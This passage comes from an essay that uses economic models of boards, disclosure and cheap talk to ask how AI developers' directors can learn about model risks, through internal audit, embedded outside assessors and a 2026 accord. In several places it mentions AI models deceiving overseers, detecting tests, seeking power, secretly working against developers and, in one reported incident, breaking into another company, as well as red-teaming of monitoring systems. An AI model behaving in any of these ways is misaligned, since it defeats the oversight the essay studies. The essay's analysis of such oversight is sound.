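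In this model, the executive only has to name a plan, but a board usually asks for more, such as how reliable a safeguard is or how many customers could safely use the AI model. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much an informed person will tell a less informed person who then makes the decision. They modeled what economists call cheap talk, where the speaker's statements affect the two people only through the decision and the listener can't check them.

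Suppose the right share of applicants to admit to Heron is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the executive knows the actual value. The directors want to admit exactly that share. The executive wants to admit 0.1 more, perhaps for the revenue. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the share admitted and the share it wanted.

The directors can't rely on an exact figure from the executive. If they believed it, the executive would add 0.1 to the truth. The directors would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the executive would add 0.2, and so on.

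A vague statement can be credible. The executive says either "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The directors respond with the middle of each range, so they admit 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An executive who knows that the right share is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, and so has no preference between them. If the right share is lower, the executive prefers to say "low", and if it is higher, "high". The executive gains nothing by lying, but directors who hear "high" never find out whether the right share was 0.35 or 0.95.

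If *b* now stands for the size of the bias, the number of messages is at most the largest whole number *N* for which 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.1 allows at most two messages, because the expression is 0.4 with two and 1.2 with three. A bias of 0.05 allows three. At 0.25 or more, only one message is possible, so the executive says the same thing whatever the facts are and the directors learn nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such vague but honest arrangements exist and supplied a correct one.

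This gives a second explanation for uninformative board papers, in addition to Jensen and Meckling's explanation that specific knowledge takes a lot of work to pass on. Here the executive could pass on the exact figure in a second, but the directors still couldn't rely on it, because they know the executive wants a wider release. Teaching directors about machine learning would help them follow an explanation, but it wouldn't make a biased executive's figure more believable unless they could also check it.

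In the example, the directors have the advantage of knowing exactly how biased the executive is. In practice, they would have to guess how much the executive cares about a rival's launch date. If they guess too low, they will take the executive's "high" too literally and admit too many people.

### Why a strict board may hear less

The discussion so far has left out how the directors' strictness might affect what the executive tells them. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2005) start from the board's two jobs of advising and monitoring the chief executive, who welcomes the advice but not being overruled. The board does both jobs better when it is well informed, and it depends mostly on the chief executive for information. The chief executive therefore has to decide whether the better advice that comes from sharing information is worth the greater risk of losing control.

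In the model, the chief executive knows which set of projects is relevant, and the directors can't contribute any useful expertise until they know it too. Let *V* be the chief executive's expected loss from uncertainty without the board's advice, and *v* the smaller loss with it. Telling the directors the facts raises the chance that they will impose their own choice by *p*. Keeping control is worth *w* to the chief executive, who tells them if:

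*(V − v) + pv ≥ pw*

The left side contains the gain from better advice and a smaller gain because the board will make an informed choice if it takes over. The right side contains the expected loss of control.

With invented values of 3 for *V*, 1 for *v* and 11 for *w*, the chief executive will share information only if *p* is 0.2 or less. A mild board, for which *p* is 0.1, therefore hears everything, while a strict board, for which *p* is 0.4, hears nothing and has to monitor without the facts. Shareholders who could choose any board might do best with one for which *p* is exactly 0.2, the strictest board with which the chief executive will still share information. The published article, Adams and Ferreira (2007), likewise concludes that a board friendly to management can be the best one for shareholders.

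Adams and Ferreira think it would be hard for a board to order the chief executive to tell it everything and to punish silence, because directors spend so little time at the company that they may not know what information they need. A chief executive may also have nothing to report, and a board that can't tell this apart from concealment will sometimes punish an honest person.

In their model, shareholders sometimes do better with a fully independent board than a mild one, even though the chief executive will keep quiet. This happens when the chief executive values control so highly that only a very mild board would hear anything, and the directors have a reasonable chance of learning the facts some other way. If the chief executive is almost their only source, shareholders always do better with a board mild enough to keep the chief executive talking. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee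 (SSC) would be close to that case if it relied entirely on the reports it can require from Leadership. A committee with its own route to the test staff could be stricter and still learn the facts. Adams and Ferreira similarly think that making ordinary companies' boards more independent won't improve governance unless directors also get better access to information.

Another solution is to have different people advise and monitor executives. Many German companies have a management board and a separate supervisory board that monitors it. Adams and Ferreira model an adviser who hears everything but doesn't pass it on, and a monitor who has no advisory role. The monitor often knows less than a single board would, which is a common complaint about German supervisory boards. Shareholders in the model still prefer this arrangement when the chief executive values control so highly that a single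 board would have to be very lenient. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee can act as the monitor at a company with one board. A safety committee could presumably do the same if its members didn't advise on launches.

The theory shows that managers can respond to a strict board by telling it less, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that it would be difficult to test how much managers tell their boards. The effect also depends on the chief executive being able to choose what to disclose. If a safety framework requires the same report to go to the board every time, a stricter board would still receive it but would lose the informal warnings and the background to the figures.

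### When the executives should decide

If directors know little and can't get executives to tell them more, they might do better to leave the decision to the executives. In the cheap-talk example, directors who act on a report of "low" or "high" miss the right share by varying amounts, with an average squared error of 0.031. An executive who decides alone always admits a share that is 0.1 too high by the directors' standard, which gives a squared error of 0.01, about a third of the directors' average.

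*A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) turns this comparison into a theory of who should control a board. A company has to choose the scale of a project. The best scale is *a* + *p*, where only the insiders know *a*, and *p* is now something the outside directors can learn with effort, such as how the wider market works. Profit falls with the square of the distance from the best scale. Insiders want a scale that is larger than the best one by *b*. Whichever side controls the board can choose the scale or let the other side choose, and each side tells the other only part of what it knows.

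Directors who have learned nothing should let the executive decide if the executive's bias, *b*, is smaller than the standard deviation of *a*, which measures how widely the insiders' private information varies. If *a* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is about 0.29. A bias of 0.27 is too large for the executive to convey anything by cheap talk, but the directors should still let the executive decide. If the bias is above 0.29, they should choose the middle value themselves.

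Harris and Raviv find that outside directors should usually control the board when the insiders' bias is large compared with what either side knows. Insiders should control it when their information matters far more. The clearest case for insider control is when the insiders' information varies more than six times as much as the outsiders' and also outweighs the bias. The journal version, Harris and Raviv (2008), keeps the conclusion that shareholders are sometimes better off when insiders control the board.

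Outside directors may have reason to give up control, even though they could keep it and delegate the decisions they don't understand, because they delegate too few. Once they have learned something, they keep some decisions that insiders would have made better, so learning more can even reduce the company's profit. Insiders who control the board never delegate a decision to uninformed directors, which can give directors a stronger reason to become informed.

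Executives at an AI developer could use this theory to argue that they should make the release decisions, since they know much more about the model than the directors do. But the theory measures success by profit, and it treats a release that is too wide as no worse than one that is too narrow by the same amount. If a release that is too wide could cause a disaster, the formula understates the damage from the executives' bias. A nonprofit's directors should also count harm to people outside the company, so their aims differ more from the executives' than a shareholder's would. This difference strengthens the case for leaving the decision with the board, but it also means that the executives will tell the board less.

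### Repeated dealings, reputation and the threat of dismissal

In most of these models, the board and the executive meet once. The best reply to the whole view is that real executives come back with another proposal a few months later, so an executive who overstated Heron's safeguards will need the same directors to believe the next report.

How well repeated dealings keep executives honest depends on how likely the directors are to discover an overstatement. Suppose an overstatement gets the executive a launch worth 1, but its discovery would make each of the next ten launches worth 0.3 less to the executive. If discovery is certain, the executive loses 3 to gain 1 and does better to be honest. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the expected loss is 0.6 and the executive does better to exaggerate. A safeguard that nobody attacks will look fine whether or not the executive described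 it accurately. So repeated dealings should work well for claims that are soon tested, such as how often a filter blocks harmless requests, and badly for claims about rare disasters.

A board can also build a reputation for restraint. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who deals with many subordinates and becomes known for overruling them only on important matters. The subordinates then keep looking for good ideas because they expect to get their way on most things. From outside, this looks like rubber-stamping. But a board that approves ten ordinary releases because it is saving its objections for important ones has given up much less control than a board that can't tell which releases are ordinary. The policy still requires directors who can recognize an important case.

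The board's power to dismiss the chief executive makes lying riskier, but it may also give a chief executive who already has something to hide more reason to conceal it. This power should do more good when other insiders could take over. Harris and Raviv describe a 2005 model by Raheja in which executives reveal what they know to improve their chances of becoming the next chief executive. Fama and Jensen also expected boards to learn from rival insiders. Such rivalry is useful only if the board actually decides who gets the job.

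Even directors who know nothing about a project can sometimes use a veto well. Harris and Raviv report a 2003 study by Gillette and colleagues in which insiders know which projects are good but want to go ahead with all of them, while uninformed outsiders can refuse. The average project loses money. In theory, the outsiders might refuse every project, or only the good ones might go ahead. In the experiments, only the good ones went ahead in the vast majority of cases. The outsiders' ignorance did little harm because the insiders knew that the outsiders had good reason to refuse.

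Harris and Raviv doubt that this would work if the average project were good, because people would then probably accept everything. An AI developer's board could face this problem. Suppose 99 releases in 100 bring a benefit of 1 and the other does harm. If the harm is 50, the average release is worth about 0.5, and uninformed directors should approve them all. If the harm is 200, the average release loses about 1, and they should refuse unless they have a reason to approve. Directors can't learn which is true from a long run of releases without an accident. Their default therefore depends on a guess about a very rare event, and executives may know little more about that than they do.

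Aghion and Tirole's claim that uninformed directors always approve holds because, in their model, even the executive's favourite plan is never worse for the board than no release. They note that if one plan could do real harm and the executive can prove which one it is, an uninformed board can refuse to approve anything until it has that proof. The directors must be able to verify the proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models of this kind, in which a speaker can hide evidence but can't lie about it.

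Harris and Raviv later came to a similar conclusion about shareholders. Kellogg Insight's *Shareholders vs. Management* reports their finding that people who lack information, or even have wrong information, should sometimes keep control of a decision that managers understand better. This holds only if those people recognize their own blind spots and how much the managers know that they don't. A director who thinks a one-page summary is the whole story wouldn't meet that condition.

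### When the executives don't know either

In all four models, the executive has a fairly reliable picture of the facts and is never sure of something false. Crawford and Sobel's executive knows the facts from the start, and Adams and Ferreira's learns them without effort. Aghion and Tirole's executive may fail to learn them, but knows when that has happened and proposes nothing.

An AI developer's executives can easily be unaware that a test result is misleading. The test software may have crashed, or the model may have behaved differently because it detected the test. An executive who honestly reports a misleading score has no information advantage on that point, and the board won't get a better answer by being strict or lenient. The directors are then at less of a disadvantage relative to the executives, but the release is more dangerous than anyone in the room believes. An outside director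 may do more good by asking how the company would know if the test were wrong than by trying to find out what the executives are hiding.

Knowledge also costs money to produce. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the speaker must first acquire the information, usually at a cost. In the Heron example, the directors' decision depends only on whether the right share is above or below 0.3. An executive who wanted the figure solely to persuade them would pay only for enough testing to settle that. Executives have other reasons to test a model, including fear of an accident. But when directors can't check what they hear, a more precise test is worth less to the executive who pays for it, and the developer may never run it.

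## The view that the missing knowledge can be brought to the board

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the executive lacks credibility because the directors can't check anything they hear. But much of what an AI developer knows about an AI model can be checked, because it is recorded in things like test logs or lists of the attacks that got past a filter. An executive may be unable to fake a log but still able to leave it out of the board's papers. Economists have worked out when withholding such evidence succeeds and when it reveals that the executive is hiding something.

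### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic result in 1981. Suppose someone has tested the filter on the imaginary model Heron, and the score is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. The directors know the test took place, but only the executive knows the score. The executive can show them the log or withhold it, but can't alter it. The executive also wants them to think as well of the filter as possible.

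If the executive withheld the log whatever the score, the directors would assume the average, 60, so an executive with an 80 or a 100 would show it. The directors can work this out, so they would take a withheld log to mean a 20, a 40 or a 60, which average 40. An executive with a 60 would then show the log too. That leaves a 20 or a 40, which average 30, so an executive with a 40 would also show it. Only an executive with a 20 has no reason to show the log, so the directors can infer the score if it is withheld.

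This can work even if the directors don't understand filters, as long as they know that the test exists and are willing to assume the worst when nobody shows them the result. Assuming the worst may be awkward, because it means treating a page that a colleague left out as a failed test.

In 1985, Ronald Dye showed that executives can hide bad results when others don't know whether they have any results. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody tested a release's filter, and an executive without a result can't prove that there isn't one. Out of ten such releases, five have untested filters, and the other five have filters that scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Executives with a score of 60 or more show the log, and the other seven say nothing. The directors expect an untested filter to score 60 on average, so their best guess about a silent executive's filter is (5 × 60 + 20 + 40)/7, or about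 51. If the board approves any filter that it expects to score at least 50, it will approve the one that scored 20.

If the chance that nobody ran the test falls to one in ten, only executives with a 20 stay silent, and the directors' guess about a silent executive drops to 34. A list of the tests that staff have run, even without results, would therefore help a board a great deal, provided that it comes from someone who wouldn't leave any out. A board can also decide in advance which tests to require and treat a missing result as a fail.

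Genuine evidence can still mislead. The slide that read "Cyber tests: 41%" was accurate, and a director who checked the log would have found the same figure. So the board also needs someone who can interpret the evidence and has nothing to gain from the launch.

### Internal audit and the risk officer

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, wants developers to give this work to a team inside the company. This internal audit team would check whether the company's risk management works and report to the board instead of to management. He takes the idea from the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. In that model, the teams that build and sell the product manage its risks, specialists help and challenge them, and internal audit checks both groups without taking part in the company's main business.

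A chief risk officer, the senior executive in charge of risk management, tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account, for example by reporting that the method behind it is flawed. If the risk officer reports directly to the directors, they don't have to rely on the chief executive's summary. But the risk officer is still an executive and is partly describing their own work. If the chief executive also sets the risk officer's pay, the directors are close to the cheap-talk problem again, perhaps with a smaller bias.

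Schuett would have an AI developer's auditors look for several weaknesses in its tests. Staff may never have tested for some dangerous capability, so the auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and find out what other developers run. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to how the model behaves with real users, so the auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones and check how often the predictions were right. People who built the model may play down a worrying score, so the auditors could sit in on their discussions of it. The model might also behave well only because it has detected the test, which auditors with enough technical skill could investigate themselves.

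The auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. A pause would cost the developer a lot, so the people who decide whether the safeguards are good enough have a strong reason to decide that they are. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether people are complying only on paper. Much of this doesn't require AI expertise. An auditor with access to the test system can tell the directors that a second test exists, which makes it much harder for an executive to keep quiet about it.

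Schuett concedes that internal audit has three limits. The first is that executives and researchers may find auditors annoying, and an audit can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that took further weeks or months to fix. He adds that a delay can be in the company's interest, citing Alphabet's loss of $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. A more serious limit is that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent, so he wants outside auditors as well. The last is that few people know both auditing and AI, and nobody has yet worked out a method for auditing a frontier developer.

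The evidence that internal audit works comes from other kinds of company. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. An auditor looking for fraud also has clearer rules to apply than one judging whether a safeguard is good enough. When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit unit, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee, though he had only public information to go on.

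More reports don't always leave a board better informed. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", which happens when several groups report to the directors separately and nobody combines their reports. A board might read that its safety framework is sound but never learn that the company hasn't implemented parts of it.

### Trained directors, advisers and staff

A board can also fill some of its seats with people who understand machine learning. Such a director has an idea of what to ask, such as which scaffold the testers used or how many refusals they counted as failures, but doesn't bring any new facts about the model. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, explaining something to this director costs less because they already have most of the training. The director still depends on someone else for an honest answer, and their knowledge goes out of date unless they keep up with the field. The other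 directors may also stop asking questions once they have an expert to defer to. Whoever nominates directors controls this source of knowledge, and a chief executive with a say in nominations can favour an expert who likes fast releases.

Advisers can do the reading that directors have no time for. A board might hire a law firm or a few machine-learning researchers to go through the full test records and pick out the few details that matter. The board chooses and pays them, so they don't owe their jobs to the chief executive. But they depend on the company's staff to find and explain the files. They also have to learn how the tests work, so a board that hires them in the week of a launch will get little from them. And the board has to suspect a problem before it thinks of hiring anyone.

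Staff can tell directors things that the directors would not think to ask about. An engineer who says "there was a second test, and it isn't in your papers" removes the doubt that protected Dye's executive. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. He suggests the engineer could go to internal audit, which doesn't answer to management and can take the matter to the board without sensitive details leaving the company. He admits that this isn't a typical job for auditors.

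This channel depends on employees, who may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear. The company's contracts can add to the fear. The Decoder reported in 2024 that OpenAI had just removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company take back stock options it had already granted. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its whistleblowing policy. Publishing the policy lets employees and outsiders check its terms, but not how often staff use it or what happens to them afterwards. Directors would also have to sort real warnings from ordinary disagreements between colleagues, and would probably need technical help to do so.

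### Outside evaluators before 2026's agreements

OpenAI has let outside organizations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined, among other things, how well the model could plan laboratory work, carry out cyberattacks and deceive the people overseeing it. Tests like these give a board a second measurement from people who don't work for the head of product. The developer still chooses the evaluators and decides when they get access to the model.

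A test of the finished model may also come too late to show how the model learned to behave as it does. Apollo Research, an organization that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, wants outsiders to assess the whole training run, including intermediate versions of the model, the behavior that training rewarded, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Directors could make good use of the last item because it concerns the conduct of the executives they are supposed to monitor and takes little technical knowledge to follow.

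An outside evaluation can end without a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the organization examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and declined to give a formal assessment. A board paper could truthfully state that Apollo had examined the model, and directors who read no further would take this as good news.

Evaluators can check a developer's reasoning as well as its model. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about the automation of AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing of the questions, and earlier research on how badly people answer such surveys. A director with no training in machine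 learning can understand that objection and put it to the chief executive.

Evaluators have also attacked the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities. Each company's own staff had presumably not found these weaknesses, so even honest executives couldn't have told the board about them.

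Outsiders also face an information problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they rated the agents' judgment as significantly worse than human researchers'.

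Money and access can also affect what an evaluator is willing to publish. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, but that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. Such an evaluator has no fee to lose, but a developer that disliked its findings could still deny it further access.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

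On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement that combines several of these channels. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
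2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

A committee that really gets separate reports from all these people would be in a strong position, because an executive who wanted to hide a bad result would know that the checking team or the outside auditor might mention it. Schuett recommends something close to this, but he insists that the checking team not answer to management. Mascellino mentions no rule about who appoints the team or can dismiss its members, and a chief executive with both powers could capture it fairly easily.

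The accord also gives the committee only a part in what Fama and Jensen call monitoring. Each company decides whether the committee ratifies anything, including releases, so a company could comply by sending the committee a report some weeks after a launch.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard notes that it does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can pick its own evaluator and agree with it on what to examine. The signatories promised to meet regularly to work out standards and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced steps on the third layer.

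### Anthropic and METR

Both companies had already promised more than the accord requires. In early September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers bring outside evaluators into their offices, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do so. These evaluators, known as embedded assessors, work inside the developer and can use some of its internal systems.

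Anthropic announced its arrangement with the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the study of how to make models behave as intended.

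Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This right to disagree works against the kind of silence Dye described, because readers learn that the evidence exists and that the evaluator thinks they should see it. They can then draw their own conclusions if the company withholds it.

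METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. CNA places SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in that tier. SecureBio is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons, one of the subjects on which a board would most want an independent opinion.

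Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison slightly overstates METR's independence, because Anthropic chose METR, while a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't ask them to leave. Experts quoted by CNA raised the same concern about OpenAI. CNA also reported that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

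### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November 2026. It announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and, as ITPro reported, OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length on his blog, thezvi:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
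| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

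Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The third claim covers internal use, which a board can easily miss if it only looks at releases.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so here too readers will know that something is missing.

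The limits on conversations are more troubling. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be included before they discuss anything of substance. An engineer who wants to mention a missing test therefore has to do so with the company's knowledge. If the engineer decides not to, Apollo never learns that there was anything to ask for, so it has no refusal to report.

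In September, Altman pledged "employee-like access", and critics have compared the agreements with that pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, points out that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the research teams. It also quotes METR's October standard, under which evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is less extensive than METR had proposed.

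Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and that none of them had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. According to the story Boise State Public Radio carried, the company also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company is sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. These replies are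 a reasonable defence of a pilot program, but they don't show that the assessors have what an employee has. The comparison with Anthropic's terms for METR also suggests that OpenAI could have offered more.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of such an evaluator. This gap would concern a board most, because directors could read all the reports and still not know whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen every result before it recommended a release. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It may come closer to filling the gap, because Transluce would receive information on how test results affect release decisions.

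The assessors' reports are meant mainly for the public and for OpenAI's researchers. Public reporting is central to the principles for embedded evaluations that Apollo Research published in early November. Accounts of the four agreements don't mention a separate report to the board or to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). But under the accord, a board committee should receive the outside evaluators' reports, so the committee has good grounds to ask for them if OpenAI counts these assessments towards its commitments.

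The board also has good grounds to ask for the unredacted versions. OpenAI removes material because outsiders could misuse it or competitors could copy it. Neither concern justifies withholding it from the company's own directors, who have to keep such information confidential. The directors could also meet the assessors without executives present and ask which employees they had wanted to interview but couldn't. Most directors could understand the answer without technical training.

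## The view that bargaining power matters more than knowledge

Suppose the directors of Heron's developer have met the outside assessors without executives present and read the full reports. They know that the filter misses a quarter of planted attacks, and they want to hold the model back until the filter improves. The chief executive says she will resign if they do, and everyone in the room believes that most of the researchers would follow her to a rival. The directors put the net harm from the release at 30 and the damage from losing her and the researchers at 40, so they approve the release. No auditor or assessor could have changed the result, because the directors already knew everything relevant.

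OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days, which showed how much bargaining power a chief executive can have. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) highlights the staff's overwhelming opposition and suggests that it could encourage employees elsewhere to defy unpopular boards. A chief executive's threat to leave puts much more pressure on a board when hundreds of other people would leave too.

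Some directors may be unwilling to refuse even if nobody threatens them. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, report a 1992 survey, with few American respondents, in which 75 per cent of directors said they set strategy and overall direction but only 45 per cent said they monitored top management. Speaking up can also be risky. In a 1998 model by Warther, a director who reveals a bad impression of the chief executive may lose the seat if the other directors disagree. Four of Heron's seven directors might want to stop the release but keep quiet because each expects to be alone.

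### How a successful chief executive weakens the board

A chief executive can also bargain over who sits on the board, long before any particular release comes up. Hermalin and Weisbach's *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998) is the standard model of this. "Endogenously chosen" means that the board's makeup results from the company's own history. The model has four steps:

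1. The chief executive runs the company for a while, and the directors use the results to estimate how able she is.
2. The directors either replace her with someone from a pool of candidates, or negotiate with her over her pay and the board's membership.
3. The board decides whether to pay for more information about her ability. A more independent board is more likely to do so.
4. The directors use anything they have learned to keep or replace her. The final profit depends on the ability of whoever is then in charge.

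Once the directors have decided to keep a chief executive, further information can only put her job at risk, so she wants a board that is less likely to look for it. If she has done well, the directors expect any replacement to be worse, which gives her the bargaining power to get such a board.

An executive with bargaining power could demand only money, but the directors will more readily give up some independence. Suppose they would ideally investigate her 60 per cent of the time. Cutting this to 50 per cent makes them worse off by the equivalent of 1 in pay, and cutting it to 40 per cent by 4, because the harm grows faster than the cut. Each cut of ten percentage points is worth 2 to her. If she can demand a total gain of 5, the directors could pay her 5 more. But if they cut investigations to 50 per cent and pay her 3 more, she gains the same amount and they lose only 4. Cutting to 40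 per cent would add a loss of 3 and save only 2 in pay, so the directors stop at 50 per cent.

If the new board comes to regard 50 per cent as ideal, the next cut will also seem to do little harm. Over several good years, the board could become quite lenient without anyone agreeing to the whole change. Hermalin and Weisbach predict that independence declines over a chief executive's tenure.

A good record also makes an investigation less useful. Suppose a replacement would be worth 50 to the company, and the chief executive is equally likely to be worth 30 or 70. An investigation that reveals her value is worth 10, because half the time the directors would replace her and gain 20. If her record has raised the two possibilities to 60 and 100, they would keep her either way, and the investigation is worth nothing.

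The model describes hiring and firing, so applying it to releases extends it. An AI developer's directors will probably judge the chief executive by sales and technical progress, which reveal little about how carefully she handles rare dangers. A run of popular launches would strengthen her position against the board without making the next launch any safer. There may also be very few capable replacements whom the staff would accept.

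Hermalin and Weisbach's 2003 survey, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, lists eight predictions of their own model. They find strong evidence for five, including that companies add independent directors after poor results, and know of no tests of the other three. Later studies mostly support the model. Adams and her co-authors cite one in which longer-serving chief executives have less independent boards, though another finds no significant link. A link wouldn't prove that bargaining was the cause, since a chief executive who stays long enough will outlast the directors who hired her.

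The loss of oversight may also be fairly small. *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (Celentano, 2020) fits a related model to data and finds that most of what the two sides bargain over ends up in the chief executive's pay. Shareholders may reasonably accept a more lenient board to help keep an exceptional chief executive, but the people a dangerous AI model could hurt have no part in the negotiation.

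### Harm that falls outside the company

Suppose releasing Heron would earn the company 10 and cause expected harm of 50 to people outside it, for which the company would have to pay 4 in compensation. The release would cause an expected net loss of 40 overall, but the shareholders would gain 6. A board that serves only the shareholders would therefore approve it, even if the board knew all these figures and the chief executive obeyed its every instruction.

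Making the company pay for all the harm would solve this, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and victims might struggle to prove which model an attacker had used. Better information and stronger directors help a board protect the people it serves, so if it serves the wrong people, these improvements may just make it better at approving releases like this one.

Shareholders sometimes care about other people too, but the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that this may not be enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes its title from their argument. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a careful company because it plans to cut the safeguards. A shareholder with one vote in a million can't affect the outcome, doesn't feel responsible for it, and sells. Directors who foresee this cut the safeguards themselves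 to keep control. Others do so without any bidder because they believe the law requires them to maximize the shareholders' returns. Fama and Jensen relied on the threat of a takeover to keep managers honest, but in this argument the same threat leads a careful company to cut its safeguards.

### Whether a different legal form helps

The business could change whom its board serves by adopting a nonprofit parent or becoming a public benefit corporation. Under either structure, the board could count the full harm of 50 and refuse to release Heron. Hart and Zingales themselves suggest shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations as ways to prevent the drift.

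*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to weaken shareholders, but others also have a stake in the companies' future profits. These "superstakeholders" include employees paid partly in shares and large technology companies that both invest in a developer and supply it. Developers depend unusually heavily on scarce researchers and on big companies' resources, so these groups can push for profit without controlling any votes. An engineer with $2 million in shares has much the same reason to want a launch as an investor, and can also threaten to quit. Hwang and Lund, however, expect staff who believe in the mission to hold managers to it. The same engineer could care about both the shares and the mission, and it is hard to know beforehand which will matter more.

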